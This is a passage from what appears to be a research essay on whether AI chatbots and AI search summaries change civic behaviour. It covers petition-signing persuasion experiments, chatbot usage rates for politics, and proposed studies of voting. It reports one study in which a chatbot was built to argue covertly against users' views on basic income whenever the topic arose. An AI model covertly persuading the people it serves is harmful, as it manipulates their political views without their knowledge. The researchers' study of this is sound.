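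The persuasive chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects, but AI summaries don't include a request to act. Comparing different versions of the persuasive chat is more useful for testing whether feeling informed replaces action, because the researchers also asked people how much they had learned.

Versions of the chat that left people feeling they had learned more also changed their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. The correlations between this feeling and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The conscience route predicts a clearly negative correlation and the confidence route a clearly positive one. However, the first experiment had only 15 versions and the second eight, so the true correlation with signing in the first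 could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4.

The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading people. A model told to concentrate on information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight. A model that could combine all the methods raised it by 23.7 points, and one that used *implementation intentions* (concrete plans for when and how to act) raised it by 21.2. So giving people a lot of information didn't make them passive, but other methods got more of them to act.

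Most of the extra signatures came from people who had already supported the petition, whereas the chats changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't. The supporters resemble Lazarsfeld and Merton's citizen, who already cares and has opinions about what should be done. A few minutes with a model that asked for action got many of them to sign, so whatever had stopped them was easy to overcome. But a petition takes only a minute to sign, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to more demanding actions. They also warn that people may not have such conversations unless they are paid to.

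### How seldom people raise politics

How much chatbots could affect civic action also depends on how often people ask them about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For some participants, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants after a single openly persuasive conversation.

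One reason is that the chatbot had few openings to persuade people. The researchers chose basic income because it connects to work and money, and they added news stories and suggested questions about the economy to create more openings. Still, 40% of the people who had the persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, which were weeks away. Participants earned money for having at least ten conversations a week, and someone who had exactly ten would have had 80 over the eight weeks. At the 0.7% rate, only about half of the people with 80 conversations would have discussed the midterms even once.

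Other counts are also low. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Using a much broader definition of politics, Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. The conversations are not representative of AI users, but in the political ones people mostly asked for information, drafted text or worked through documents, and seldom stated opinions.

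Some of that drafting is part of civic action. Zu counts a complaint to a public agency as political. A person who asks a chatbot to help write to a council member is trying to contact an official, however informed they feel. AI could increase civic action by making it less work, but Zu's data can't show how many of the letters people sent.

Chatbots could do only limited harm to turnout, because only 8% of US adults in Van Green's survey had asked one about the midterms. Even if one in ten of them had stayed home because of the answer, turnout would have been less than one percentage point lower. AI summaries on search pages reach many more people, so even a small effect on each reader could lower turnout by more.

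### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to have given people ordinary AI summaries and then recorded what they do as citizens. Xu and colleagues measured intentions, Hackenburg and colleagues measured real signatures after persuasion, and Luettgau and colleagues describe field data linking chatbot use to behaviour as "extremely sparse".

Researchers could test whether people who see AI summaries vote less often, largely by combining two existing methods. Agarwal and Sen's browser extension can hide AI Overviews for a random group, and Chmel and colleagues matched consenting participants to official voting records.

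The main obstacle to measuring an effect on voting is sample size. Agarwal and Sen had just under 400 people in each of their two main groups. If about half of them would have voted anyway, an experiment that size could reliably detect only a change in turnout of about 10 percentage points or more, which is far more than a few weeks of summaries is likely to cause. Detecting a one-point change would take about 39,000 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted before.

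A smaller act would be easier to study. With about 1,800 people in each group, researchers could detect a rise in petition signing from 10% to 13%. At the end of the quiz experiment from the first section, in which a random half of summary readers learn their scores, they could offer everyone a petition on each side of a real local measure and the date of the next hearing. If learning that they had overrated themselves made people more likely to sign or attend, feeling informed would have been holding them back, and if it made them less likely to, feeling informed would have been helping them act.
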